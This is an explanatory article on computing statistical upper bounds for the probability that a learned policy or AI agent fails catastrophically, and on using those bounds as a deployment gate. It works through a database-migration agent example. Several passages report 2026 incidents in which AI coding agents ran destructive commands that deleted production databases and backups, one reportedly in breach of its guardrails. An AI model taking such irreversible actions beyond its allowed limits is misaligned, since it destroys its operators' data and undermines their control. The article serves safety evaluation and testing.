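# Bounding the probability that a learned policy fails catastrophically, and using the bound to decide on deployment

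## What is bounded, and what the deployment rule says

In robotics and machine learning, a policy is a system that chooses the next movement or command based on inputs such as camera images, sensor readings or text. A learned policy gets its behaviour from training, not from rules a programmer wrote, and nobody can tell from its parameters what it will do in every situation. Developers therefore test it before release, but they can run only a finite number of tests, and a policy that has behaved well in two hundred trials may still fail catastrophically in the next.

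An evaluator uses the results of such trials to compute a statistical upper bound on the probability that a trial ends in catastrophe, and releases the policy only if the bound is no higher than a limit fixed beforehand. The evaluator needs no access to the policy's internals, which matters when someone else built the policy. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) consider telecom operators who must accept or reject radio-control policies from several vendors, and who may receive them only as sealed programs or remote services.

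### Runs, scores and the failure probability

The policy under test is one fixed version of the trained system, with the settings it will have in deployment. A run is one complete trial of the policy on one task. Each run scores 1 if it ends in catastrophe and 0 otherwise.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, write this down formally. Let X be the starting conditions of a run, drawn from some distribution of conditions, and let Z stand for all the remaining chance, in the environment and in the policy's own choices. The function c(X, Z) equals 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is then

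$$p = \mathbb{E}[c(X, Z)],$$

the average of the score over both sources of chance. Z matters a good deal for AI agents, since an agent that receives the same task twice may go about it differently and succeed only once. Each task thus has its own chance of ending badly, and p is the average of those chances over the mix of tasks.

For example, a software company might want to deploy an AI agent to move customers' databases from old servers to new ones. Each migration counts as one task and one run, however many commands the agent issues. A migration fails catastrophically if customer data is lost beyond recovery. The company will deploy the agent if tests show, at 95% confidence, that at most 5% of migrations fail catastrophically.

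Suppose the agent is harmless on ordinary migrations but destroys the data in 40% of those where the backups are on the same storage as the live database. Then p is 0.4% if such migrations make up 1% of the tasks and 8% if they make up 20%, even though the agent is the same. A failure probability is therefore meaningful only for a stated distribution of tasks. GS and colleagues account for this by computing a separate bound for each level of sensor and actuator noise and mapping the conditions under which a policy is acceptable.

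Defining the catastrophe requires as much care as defining the distribution, as two incidents from 2026 show. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes a case closer to the example, in which the coding agent Claude Code ran destructive commands during a server migration and deleted the database and backups of Alexey Grigorev, who runs a site for data courses.

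Both owners got their data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that PocketOS's cloud provider restored its files, apparently in full. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that Amazon's cloud service restored Grigorev's data within 24 hours of his paying for faster support. Both runs therefore score 1 if the failure is defined as "deleted the live database" and 0 if it is defined as "lost beyond recovery". Under the second definition, the PocketOS score would have changed from 1 to 0 within days, because the provider at first indicated that it could not recover anything. An evaluator has to decide in advance what counts as recovery and how long to wait for it.

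A definition of failure can also be too narrow to be useful by itself. In the example, an agent that refuses every migration has a failure probability of zero. GS and colleagues avoid this by counting a run as a failure if the policy either breaks a safety limit or does not reach its goal, but their failure probability then no longer separates unfinished jobs from dangerous ones. For a gate against data loss, the narrower definition is right, combined with a separate test of whether the agent completes its work.

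### Why average performance hides catastrophes

Developers usually report how often an agent succeeds, which doesn't show how much harm its failures do. Suppose two migration agents each complete 97% of their tasks. In the remaining 3%, the first stops with an error message and leaves the old database as it was, while the second wipes it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize standard benchmarks for counting a harmless formatting error and a deleted file equally, as one failure each. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still look good in an average.

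A heavy penalty for catastrophes makes a policy's true average score reflect the risk, but that average is still hard to measure. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. Any driving policy that fails more often than once in 100 million miles then has a negative expected value. But the company would have to drive something like 100 million miles before its measured average reflected this, because the penalty only enters the average if an accident happens during testing. Their experiments with a simulated humanoid had the same problem. A typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes, more than the training itself, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

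The failure probability p is an average that counts only catastrophes, so good results elsewhere cannot offset them. It can still hide how the risk is spread. A p of 1% could describe an agent that has a 1% chance of catastrophe on every migration, or one that always destroys the data of customers with a particular database version, if those customers make up 1% of the tasks.

Average performance is good enough in some settings. *Low stakes alignment*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes them as settings where no handful of decisions matters much, and where developers can collect new data and retrain the system before its mistakes add up to anything serious. Formally, the system's total shortfall against a well-behaved one over T decisions should grow no faster than ρk√T, up to a constant. Here ρ is the most harm a single decision can do, and k is the delay, counted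 in decisions, before retraining takes effect. When ρk is small compared with everything at stake, the shortfall per decision becomes negligible as T grows. If an agent can permanently delete a database, ρ is large, and retraining the agent afterwards does not bring the data back.

Christiano treats catastrophes as the other half of the problem. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people will not accept it even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour on a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. He would also have the judge check that the system made a catastrophically bad choice, in circumstances plausible enough that we could expect it to cope. By that standard, the PocketOS deletion is a strong candidate for a score of 1, however much the cloud provider recovered.

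### The gate and its two numbers

Under the deployment rule, or gate, the company deploys the agent if an upper bound on its failure probability p is at most ε, the largest failure probability the company chooses to accept. The company computes the bound from the scores of n test runs. It also chooses an error level δ, and the bound must be at least p with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee must hold for the n runs the company actually performed, not only in the limit of very many runs. GS and colleagues state the same rule, with 0.05 as an example threshold.

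In the migration example, ε and δ are both 5%, but they measure different things. The threshold ε is the highest probability of losing a database in a migration that the company will accept. The error level δ limits the chance that a bad agent passes the test because it happened to draw an easy set of tasks. Lowering δ from 5% to 1% gives the company better protection against a lucky test, but an agent that destroys data in 4% of migrations remains acceptable. To rule out that agent, the company has to lower ε below 4%.

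Nuclear engineers have used such a pair for decades. Grabaskas, Bucknor and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Safety Margin Using the Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization (RISMC)*, trace it to a 1988 amendment that let operators analyse loss-of-coolant accidents with realistic simulations if they showed a "high level of probability" of staying within the safety limits. The US regulator later accepted 95% as high enough, and the usual way to meet the requirement became to calculate a value that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of simulated outcomes stay below. Engineers call this the 95/95 criterion, and *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* shows that it requires at least 59 simulations. The 95% of outcomes corresponds to 1 − ε, and the 95% confidence, which describes the accuracy of the sampling, corresponds to 1 − δ. Grabaskas and colleagues add that the confidence figure is not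 conservative in the same way as the figure for outcomes.

Any threshold above zero is hard to reconcile with Christiano's definition of a catastrophe as an event that must not happen even once. An agent exactly at the 5% threshold would more likely than not destroy some customer's data within its first fourteen migrations. But no amount of testing can support ε = 0, because a set of test runs with no observed catastrophe is always compatible with some small positive p. A threshold of zero would therefore reject every policy. Christiano assumes that some policies never cause a catastrophe whatever the environment does, but he still measures a learning method partly by its probability of catastrophic failure. A company that sets ε at 5% for lost customer data is either treating the loss as less than a catastrophe in his sense or relying on other safeguards to catch it.

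### What 95% confidence means

Suppose the migration agent's true failure probability is 8%, and many evaluation teams each draw their own n migrations and compute their own 95% upper bound. In the long run, at most 5% of the teams get a bound below 8%. A team approves the agent only if its bound is 5% or less, so at most 5% of the teams approve it. The same argument works for every p above ε, so if a given policy's failure probability exceeds ε, the gate approves it with probability at most δ. There is no similar guarantee about how often the gate refuses a good policy.

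The 95% is a property of the procedure before the data come in. Afterwards, the bound either lies above the true p or does not, so an approval does not mean "there is a 95% chance that this policy is safe". Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this misreading the fundamental confidence fallacy. Jerzy Neyman, who created the theory in the 1930s, had already asked whether a 95% probability attaches to one particular computed interval, and replied that the answer was "obviously in the negative".

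A deliberately silly procedure, modelled on one of theirs, shows the gap. An evaluator ignores the tests and rolls a twenty-sided die. On a 20 she reports an upper bound of 0%, and on anything else she reports 100%. For any policy that can fail, her number is at least p in nineteen cases out of twenty, so it meets the definition of a 95% upper bound. But when she reports 0% for such a policy, the bound is certain to be wrong, and the gate would deploy only in those cases. Sensible bounds use the data and do far better, but their 95% still describes how often the procedure gives a number that is at least p, not how likely a particular reported bound is to be correct.

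Even with a sensible bound, the share of approvals that are mistaken depends on which policies developers submit. Suppose they submit 1,000, of which 980 have a failure probability just above the threshold and 20 never fail. The gate may approve about 5% of the bad policies, which is 49, along with the 20 good ones, so 71% of approvals are mistakes. If instead 980 are good and 20 are bad, the same procedure with the same guarantee makes about one mistake per thousand approvals. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, make this point about a related certificate, which covers the data a policy learns from and not the policy itself. Their δ limits the probability that a certificate is issued and is wrong. The probability that an issued certificate is wrong can be higher, especially where certificates are rare.

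To get a probability for one particular policy, an evaluator needs information from outside the test. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, identifies this as usually a prior distribution, which here would describe how plausible each value of p was before testing. The result is then a credence, or degree of belief, about that policy. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) instead treats the policy as a random draw. It bounds the rate of "false go" decisions, provided that the new policy and the earlier ones used for calibration are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Selecting which policies to submit breaks that condition, as does a training process that changes over time. Even when the condition holds, the bound applies to policies drawn from that source, so it is less informative about a company's single unusual policy.

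Training in statistics does not reliably prevent this misreading. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret such results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval, including that the true value lies inside it with 95% probability. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire's method, but later surveys in Spain and China found similar difficulties.

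Neyman's own interpretation of confidence limits suits a deployment gate rather well. As Morey and colleagues recount, he wanted a rule of behaviour under which people act as if the true value lay within the limits and their long-run error rate is controlled. A regulator who applies such a gate to hundreds of policies can use this guarantee as it stands. A company about to release a single agent probably wants to know how likely that agent is to be over the threshold, but the confidence level is not that probability.

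### What the simplest bound assumes

The simplest bound models the n scores as tosses of a coin that lands on "catastrophe" with probability p. This model is correct under three assumptions.

1. The policy is fixed. Every test run uses the same trained parameters, instructions, tools and sampling settings, and the company deploys that same version. An agent that keeps notes from one migration to the next is already a slightly different policy each time.
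2. The runs are independent draws from the deployment distribution, the mix of tasks and conditions that the agent will meet in use. GS and colleagues secure independence in simulation by resetting the simulator before each episode and drawing the starting state and all the noise afresh. For the migration agent, this means a clean copy of the servers for every run, and tasks that come at random from the real mix instead of from an engineer's list of interesting cases.
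3. The detector does not err. The detector is the person, program or model that decides whether a run was a catastrophe. If it overlooks a corrupted table, the run scores 0 and the bound comes out too low.

The 95% is conditional on all three. A larger n reduces chance error, but it doesn't correct for a test mix that omits the difficult customers or a detector that never opens the restored backup.

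## Computing an upper bound from test runs

Suppose the migration agent completes 200 test migrations and loses a customer's data in two of them. The observed failure rate is 1%, but an agent that fails 2% of the time would do at least this well in nearly a quarter of 200-migration tests. The company therefore needs to find the highest failure probability p at which this result is still plausible.

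A common shortcut assumes the observed failure rate follows a bell curve and adds a margin based on the spread of the results. For two failures in 200 runs, this gives a 95% upper bound of 2.2%. The bell curve is a poor approximation when failures are rare, which is when a deployment decision most needs an accurate bound. If the agent has no failures, the results have no spread and the shortcut gives an upper bound of zero, even after only ten runs. But an agent with a failure probability of 1% has a 13% chance of completing 200 runs without a failure, so the shortcut's bound would be too low in at least 13% of such tests, instead of the 5% that a 95% bound allows. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls the shortcut a relic of the days when computation was expensive.

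The alternatives below hold for any finite number of runs, provided that the policy is fixed, the runs are independent and the detector makes no errors. Given k failures in n runs, an evaluator rules out a candidate value of p if a policy with that failure probability would have less than a δ chance of failing k times or fewer. The upper bound is the highest candidate that remains. The Clopper-Pearson method calculates the probability of k or fewer failures exactly. Hoeffding's inequality and the Chernoff bound overestimate it, so they rule out fewer candidates and give higher upper bounds.

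All bounds here are one-sided unless stated otherwise, so the whole error level δ covers the risk that a bound is too low.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Wassily Hoeffding published the best-known of these bounds in 1963. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$p \le \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Two failures in 200 runs give an observed failure rate of 1%. With δ = 5%, the margin is 8.7 percentage points, so the upper bound is 9.7% and the agent fails a 5% deployment threshold.

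The proof starts from Markov's inequality: if a quantity is never negative and averages at most 1, it can reach 20 or more at most one time in twenty. To use this, take a positive number λ and compute exp(λ(p − X)) for each run, where X is the run's score. The result is large when the agent does better than its true failure probability would suggest. Hoeffding showed that for any score between 0 and 1 with mean p, the average of this quantity is at most exp(λ²/8). Because the runs are independent, the averages multiply, and Markov's inequality gives

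$$\Pr\left[p - \frac{k}{n} \ge t\right] \le \exp\left(-n\lambda t + \frac{n\lambda^2}{8}\right).$$

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin in the formula.

The bound is loose because the term λ²/8 allows for the largest variance that a score between 0 and 1 can have, which is 1/4, the variance of a fair coin. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a variance of about 0.01, so its results fluctuate far less than the inequality allows. When failures are common, the difference between Hoeffding's inequality and the exact calculation is small. In Langford's example of a classifier with 38 mistakes in 100 cases, a two-sided 90% interval runs from 26% to 50% with Hoeffding's inequality and from 30% to 47% with the exact calculation.

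### The Chernoff bound with relative entropy

The same argument gives a much better bound if the evaluator uses the fact that each score is either 0 or 1. The average of exp(−λX) is then exactly pe^(−λ) + 1 − p, with no need for a worst-case variance. Markov's inequality now gives

$$\Pr[\text{at most } k \text{ failures}] \le e^{\lambda k}\left(pe^{-\lambda} + 1 - p\right)^n.$$

Choosing the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest turns it into exp(−n·KL(k/n ‖ p)), where

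$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

This is the relative entropy between two coins, one that lands on "catastrophe" with probability q and one with probability p. It is zero when q = p and grows as q and p move apart. The upper bound is the largest p for which KL(k/n ‖ p) is at most ln(1/δ)/n, which a computer can quickly find by trial and error. Two failures in 200 runs give a bound of 3.8%, so the agent that failed the 5% gate under Hoeffding's inequality now passes.

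Langford recovers Hoeffding's formula from this one by replacing the relative entropy with a smaller quantity, 2(p − k/n)². The Chernoff bound is therefore never higher than Hoeffding's. He also lists a simpler version that needs no numerical search:

$$p \le \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{2(k/n)\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

It gives 5.7% in the example, which is too loose for this gate, but it clearly shows how the bound behaves when failures are rare. The square-root term contains the observed failure rate, so it shrinks as failures become rarer and vanishes when there are none. The last term falls in proportion to 1/n.

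### The Clopper-Pearson bound

The probability of k or fewer failures in n runs has an exact formula, the lower tail of the binomial distribution. C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson used it in 1934 to construct confidence limits for a proportion. Their one-sided upper bound is

$$\bar{p} = \max\left\{p : \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} \ge \delta\right\}.$$

For two failures in 200 runs, the bound is 3.1%, because an agent that fails 3.1% of the time has a 5% chance of failing two or fewer times in 200 runs.

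The chance that the bound is below the true failure probability is less than δ, whatever the true value of p. The binomial tail, which is the probability of k or fewer failures, falls as p rises, so the bound is too low only if the procedure has ruled out the true p. This happens only when k is so small that the probability of k or fewer failures at the true p is below δ. All such values of k have a combined probability below δ.

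Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, apply this bound to robot policies and use it for the same kind of gate. They point out that several popular intervals for a proportion, including the Wald, Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti-Coull intervals, do not guarantee the stated confidence level. In one experiment with a simulated four-legged robot, they computed the bound 1,000 times, each from 100 fresh runs, with δ set at 20%. As expected, no more than 20% of the bounds fell below the failure rate they measured over 10,000 runs. Both sets of runs came from the same simulator, so the experiment confirms the statistics but does not show how a real robot would perform.

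Because failures come in whole numbers, the bound can be more cautious than a 5% error level requires. With 92 test runs, an agent passes the 5% gate only if it has no failures, and an agent whose failure probability is just over 5% has a 0.9% chance of that. With 93 runs, an agent can also pass with one failure, and the chance of a mistaken approval jumps to almost 5%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes this kind of trade-off between exact and approximate methods, and notes that some regulators insist on exact ones. According to Vincent and colleagues, no method can improve on the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound without adding randomness. A company could add a random draw to bring the error level to exactly 5%, but two evaluators with identical test results might then reach different decisions.

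### Scores between 0 and 1

An evaluator may need to bound the average of scores that are not simply yes or no. For example, the company might record the share of each customer's data that a migration loses, or it might test difficult cases more often than they occur in practice and weight the results to compensate. The exact binomial calculation does not apply to such scores. Hoeffding's inequality and the relative-entropy bound still apply, with the average score in place of k/n, but they do not account for how much the scores vary.

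An upper bound on such an average also requires a known upper limit on the scores. Otherwise, as Vincent and colleagues explain, a loss could be too rare to appear in the test runs but large enough to push the true average above any proposed bound. The share of data lost meets this requirement because it cannot exceed 1, but the cost of a lawsuit has no natural limit.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a bound that adapts to the variation in the scores. If $\bar{X}$ is the average score and V the sample variance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true mean μ satisfies

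$$\mu \le \bar{X} + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

This is an empirical Bernstein bound. It builds on Bennett's inequality, which has the same form but requires the true variance, which is unknown. Maurer and Pontil therefore show that the true standard deviation is unlikely to exceed the measured one by more than √(2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1)). They allow an error probability of δ/2 for this step and δ/2 for Bennett's inequality, which is why the formula contains 2/δ. Substituting this limit on the standard deviation into Bennett's inequality produces the final term. That term remains even when the measured variance is zero, which is necessary because failures that have not yet happened add nothing to the measured variance.

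Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, take a different route. To test a candidate mean m, the evaluator imagines starting with one unit of money and betting before each run that the score will be low. The odds are fair if the true mean is m. If she stakes a share s of her money each time, a run with score X multiplies her capital by

$$1 + s\,\frac{m - X}{1 - m}.$$

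When the true mean is m, this factor averages 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. By Markov's inequality, she then has at most a 5% chance of ending with 20 units or more. If she reaches 20, she rules out m. The upper bound is the highest candidate she cannot rule out.

In the example with two catastrophes in 200 migrations, suppose an evaluator tests the candidate m = 5% by staking three quarters of her capital on every migration. Each harmless migration raises her capital by about 3.9%, and each catastrophe takes away three quarters of it. She ends with about 133 units, which rules the candidate out. Repeating the calculation for other candidates gives an upper bound of 3.8%, close to the Chernoff bound. If every score is 0 or 1, the relative-entropy formula gives the same bound as the best constant stake, which here is about 74%.

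The stake can also change from run to run, as long as it depends only on earlier results. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adapt the bets to the variance of the scores so far. They cap the stakes (one half and three quarters are reasonable limits) because an evaluator who bets all the money would lose it at the first score of 1. For a two-sided interval, they split the starting money between bets that the mean is lower than m and bets that it is higher. Jean Ville's stronger version of Markov's inequality ensures that the guarantee holds even if the evaluator checks the results repeatedly.

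Hoeffding's inequality corresponds to a game in which the evaluator generally loses money on average, even when the candidate is true, so she needs stronger evidence to reach 20 units. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, the betting intervals were clearly narrower than Hoeffding's and the empirical Bernstein intervals for scores with low variance and a lopsided distribution. For fair coin tosses, which have the largest possible variance, the methods performed about equally well.

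For example, suppose a faulty text conversion destroys 1% of the records in each of 200 migrations. The average loss is 1%, the same as if two migrations had lost everything and the other 198 nothing. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 9.7% in both cases, and the relative-entropy bound is 3.8% in both. The other two bounds are lower for the steady loss than for the two total losses. The empirical Bernstein bound is 5.3% instead of 7.2%, and the betting bound with a constant stake of three quarters is 3.0% instead of 3.8%.

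These figures bound the average share of data lost, not the probability of a catastrophe. The faulty text conversion destroys some data in every migration, so if the company counts any unrecoverable loss as a catastrophe, all 200 runs score 1 and the agent cannot pass the gate.

### What a clean record proves

An agent that is fit for release will often have no catastrophes in testing at all. The binomial sum then has only one term. An agent with failure probability p gets through n independent runs without a catastrophe with probability (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to δ gives the Clopper-Pearson bound

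$$\bar{p} = 1 - \delta^{1/n}.$$

After 58 clean migrations, the 95% upper bound is 5.03%, and the gate refuses the agent. After 59 it is 4.95%, and the gate approves. To find the number of runs in advance, solve for n:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

Medical researchers plan small trials in the same way. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, consider a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with it is below 31%.

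The bound is at most ln(1/δ)/n, which is easier to compute, because δ^(1/n) equals exp(−ln(1/δ)/n) and e^(−x) is never less than 1 − x. For δ = 5%, the logarithm is 2.996, which gives the rule of three: after n clean runs, the failure probability is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 200 clean migrations, that is 1.5%. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) presented the rule to surgeons, following a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The rule is close to the exact formula even at n = 20, where it gives 15% and the formula gives 14%. The article applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. The article therefore calls it premature, or even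 irresponsible, to recommend keyhole surgery as the best way to remove an appendix from the results of a single study.

The number of clean runs needed to pass a gate depends heavily on which bound is used. The table shows the smallest n for which each one-sided 95% bound is at most ε when no run ends in catastrophe. The betting row assumes a constant stake of three quarters.

| Bound | ε = 5% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
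|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clopper-Pearson | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| Chernoff, relative entropy | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| Betting, constant stake | 78 | 397 | 3,992 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 174 | 862 | 8,609 |
| Hoeffding | 600 | 14,979 | 1,497,867 |

When no run fails, Clopper-Pearson and the relative-entropy bound agree because KL(0 ‖ p) = −ln(1 − p), so both depend on (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who bets all her money on every run gets the same bound if there are no failures, but a single failure would leave her with no money and no useful bound. Limiting each stake to three quarters of her money raises the number of failure-free runs required from 59 to 78, but she would still have money to bet after a failure.

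Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound because its margin doesn't depend on the number of failures. The margin shrinks as 1/√n, so cutting ε by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many runs. When no run fails, the exact bound shrinks as 1/n, so the same cut takes only about ten times as many. For a small p, the chance of no failures in n runs is close to exp(−np), but Hoeffding's inequality only bounds it above by exp(−2np²). When p is 5%, the second exponent is a tenth of the first.

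An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 4.8% chance of completing 59 clean runs, but Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees that this chance is at most 74%, so the result looks unremarkable. Hoeffding's limit falls below 5% only after 600 clean runs, when the true chance is about 4 in 100 trillion. The empirical Bernstein bound shrinks as 1/n on a clean record because the measured variance is zero, but its remaining term is about 8.6/n instead of 3/n. Even the exact bound needs about 3/ε runs, and no sharper inequality removes that requirement.

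The rule of three also applies to parts of a test. If only 20 of 200 clean migrations involved backups on the same storage as the live database, the upper bound for those migrations is 14%, although the bound for the whole mix is 1.5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug-safety specialists use the rule for subgroups such as age bands. Regulators also have them apply it to side effects that did not occur in trials and were discovered only after a drug went on sale. The article notes that this can make a side effect appear more frequent than it is, because the upper bound from a small trial is high even for a very rare event.

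An upper bound is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate. If the company takes the 4.95% from its 59 clean runs and budgets for about 50 disasters in 1,000 migrations, it may be preparing for losses that the agent would never cause. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that an upper bound chosen out of caution can backfire when someone uses it in further calculations. They recommend a prior distribution based on everything known about the risk. Priors meant to assume nothing can lead to different estimates. After 59 clean runs, a uniform prior on p gives an average failure probability of 1.6%, and the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.8%. The gate doesn't require a prior because it depends only on whether the evidence rules out values above ε.

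### Harmful answers to a single prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson method to a language model's responses to a fixed prompt. The model responds to the prompt many times, and an automatic check scores each response as harmful or harmless, for instance by looking for words from a list. Only the model's choice of words is random, so p is the probability of a harmful answer to that prompt. The equivalent for the migration agent would be to repeat one customer's migration many times, which would reveal little about the other customers.

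Their intervals are two-sided and split the permitted error equally between the risk that the upper bound is too low and the risk that the lower bound is too high. With no harmful responses in n runs, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). A company using this bound would need 72 clean runs to pass a 5% gate, instead of 59 with a one-sided bound. The 13 extra runs are needed only because the interval also includes a lower bound, which the gate does not use.

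In one experiment, they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 model for the ingredients of an explosive, supposedly for an authorised person with peaceful purposes. They allowed 1,000 generated tokens (word fragments) for each setting of the model. None of the sampled responses was harmful, but most of the upper bounds were about 26% because the tokens covered only 12 responses. For a small Llama model and a prompt that openly mentioned a bomb, the upper bounds were between 3.8% and 5.2%, again with no harmful responses. These bounds were lower because the Llama model's answers were shorter, so the same number of tokens covered roughly 70 to 95 responses, and more responses with none harmful give a lower bound. The difference doesn't show that the Llama model was safer.

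The lower bound was zero in all these cases, and more clean samples would not have changed that. To find a lower bound, the evaluator rules out values of p too small to explain the harmful responses she has seen. The bound is the p at which the probability of k or more harmful responses is 2.5%. If k is zero, the probability of "zero or more" is 100% for every p, including p = 0, so she cannot rule out any value. A single harmful response would rule out p = 0, because a model with p = 0 could not have produced it. With one harmful response in 12, the lower bound would be 0.2%.

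Nazeri and colleagues illustrate the jump by sampling the same model at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. At 0.7 they saw no harmful responses, and the lower bound stayed at zero. At 1.0 they saw four, and both ends of the interval jumped each time one appeared. They regard the zero lower bound as a serious weakness, since a model that samples its words at random rarely has a harm probability of exactly zero. They then search the tree of possible responses directly for harmful ones. The weakness matters less for a deployment gate, because approving a policy requires an upper bound. A lower bound is useful for proving that a policy is dangerous.

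### Choosing a bound

If each run scores 0 or 1 and the company fixes the number of runs beforehand, it should use the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. The calculation takes one line in any statistics package, and neither the Chernoff bound nor Hoeffding's inequality can give a tighter bound from the same results. If none of the n runs fails, 3/n is accurate enough for discussion, but the company should use the exact formula when the bound is close to the decision threshold.

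For scores between 0 and 1, a betting bound is usually the best choice if the software is available. The empirical Bernstein bound is an alternative with an explicit formula. With a few hundred runs and a low average score, the relative-entropy bound can be tighter than the empirical Bernstein bound, as it was in the example of the faulty text conversion. Hoeffding's inequality is useful for a quick calculation when the average is near one half, or when the evaluator knows only the average score and the number of runs.

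The company should choose which bound to compute, the error level and the stakes of any betting method before it sees the results. Two valid 95% bounds can be too low on different sets of test results. An evaluator who computes both and reports the lower one may therefore be wrong more than 5% of the time.

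## How many runs are needed, and how tight the bounds are

An upper bound can be far above the true failure probability because the inequality used to derive it doesn't use all the available information or because the company has done too few runs. A better formula fixes only the first problem. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the Clopper-Pearson bound reduces the number of clean runs the migration agent needs from 600 to 59. No formula can reduce it further, because fewer clean runs would be too weak as evidence against a failure probability of 5%.

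### The lower limit on test runs

Consider any rule that approves an agent after n clean runs. An agent with failure probability p produces such a record with probability (1 − p)^n, and the rule then approves it. If p is above ε, the approval is a mistake, which a valid rule may make with probability at most δ. This must hold even for an agent whose p is barely above ε, so

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le \delta.$$

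Solving for n gives about ln(1/δ)/ε, the same minimum as for the Clopper-Pearson bound, so no rule that approves every clean record can work with fewer runs. The proof holds however the rule turns the results into a bound, so it also covers future methods. It assumes that the runs are random draws from the deployment mix and that the company has no other evidence about the agent.

A company could approve agents after fewer test runs by approving only a random share of those that pass. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 12.9% chance of completing 40 runs without a failure. If the company approved a random 39% of the agents that did this, it would approve an agent with that failure rate only 5% of the time, but it would also reject 61% of the agents that never fail. With no test runs at all, it could approve one agent in twenty at random and keep the same 5% error level.

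Uesato and colleagues give the minimum as 1/ε runs. This is the right order of magnitude, but it gives only about 63% confidence when no run fails, and reaching 95% takes three times as many runs. In their appendix, they also overstate the chance of seeing no failures in 2/p runs, putting it above 50% when the formula beside that claim gives 13.5%.

### How often a safe agent passes

The error level δ does not limit how often the gate refuses a good agent, and a single unlucky run can cause such a refusal. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli call the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk, which are terms from industrial testing.

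Requiring 59 clean runs carries a high producer's risk. An agent that loses data in 1% of migrations is five times safer than the test requires, but it fails the test 45% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an agent needs a failure probability below 0.09%, nearly 60 times lower than the threshold. This ratio is about the same at stricter thresholds, because the required number of clean runs grows as ε shrinks.

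The company can reduce this risk by planning a longer test that allows some failures. The table shows how often agents of different quality pass under four rules, each with a 5% error level.

| Rule | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 2% | p = 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 59 runs, no failures | 94% | 55% | 30% | 4.8% |
| 93 runs, at most 1 failure | 99.6% | 76% | 44% | 5.0% |
| 124 runs, at most 2 failures | over 99.9% | 87% | 55% | 5.0% |
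| 153 runs, at most 3 failures | over 99.9% | 93% | 63% | 4.9% |

Good agents are more likely to pass the longer tests because the allowed failure rate is higher, rising from zero in the first row to 2% in the last. An agent with a 1% failure probability has a 55% chance of passing the shortest test and a 93% chance of passing one with 94 more runs. An agent with a 2% failure probability has a 90% chance of passing only if the company plans 311 runs and accepts up to nine failures.

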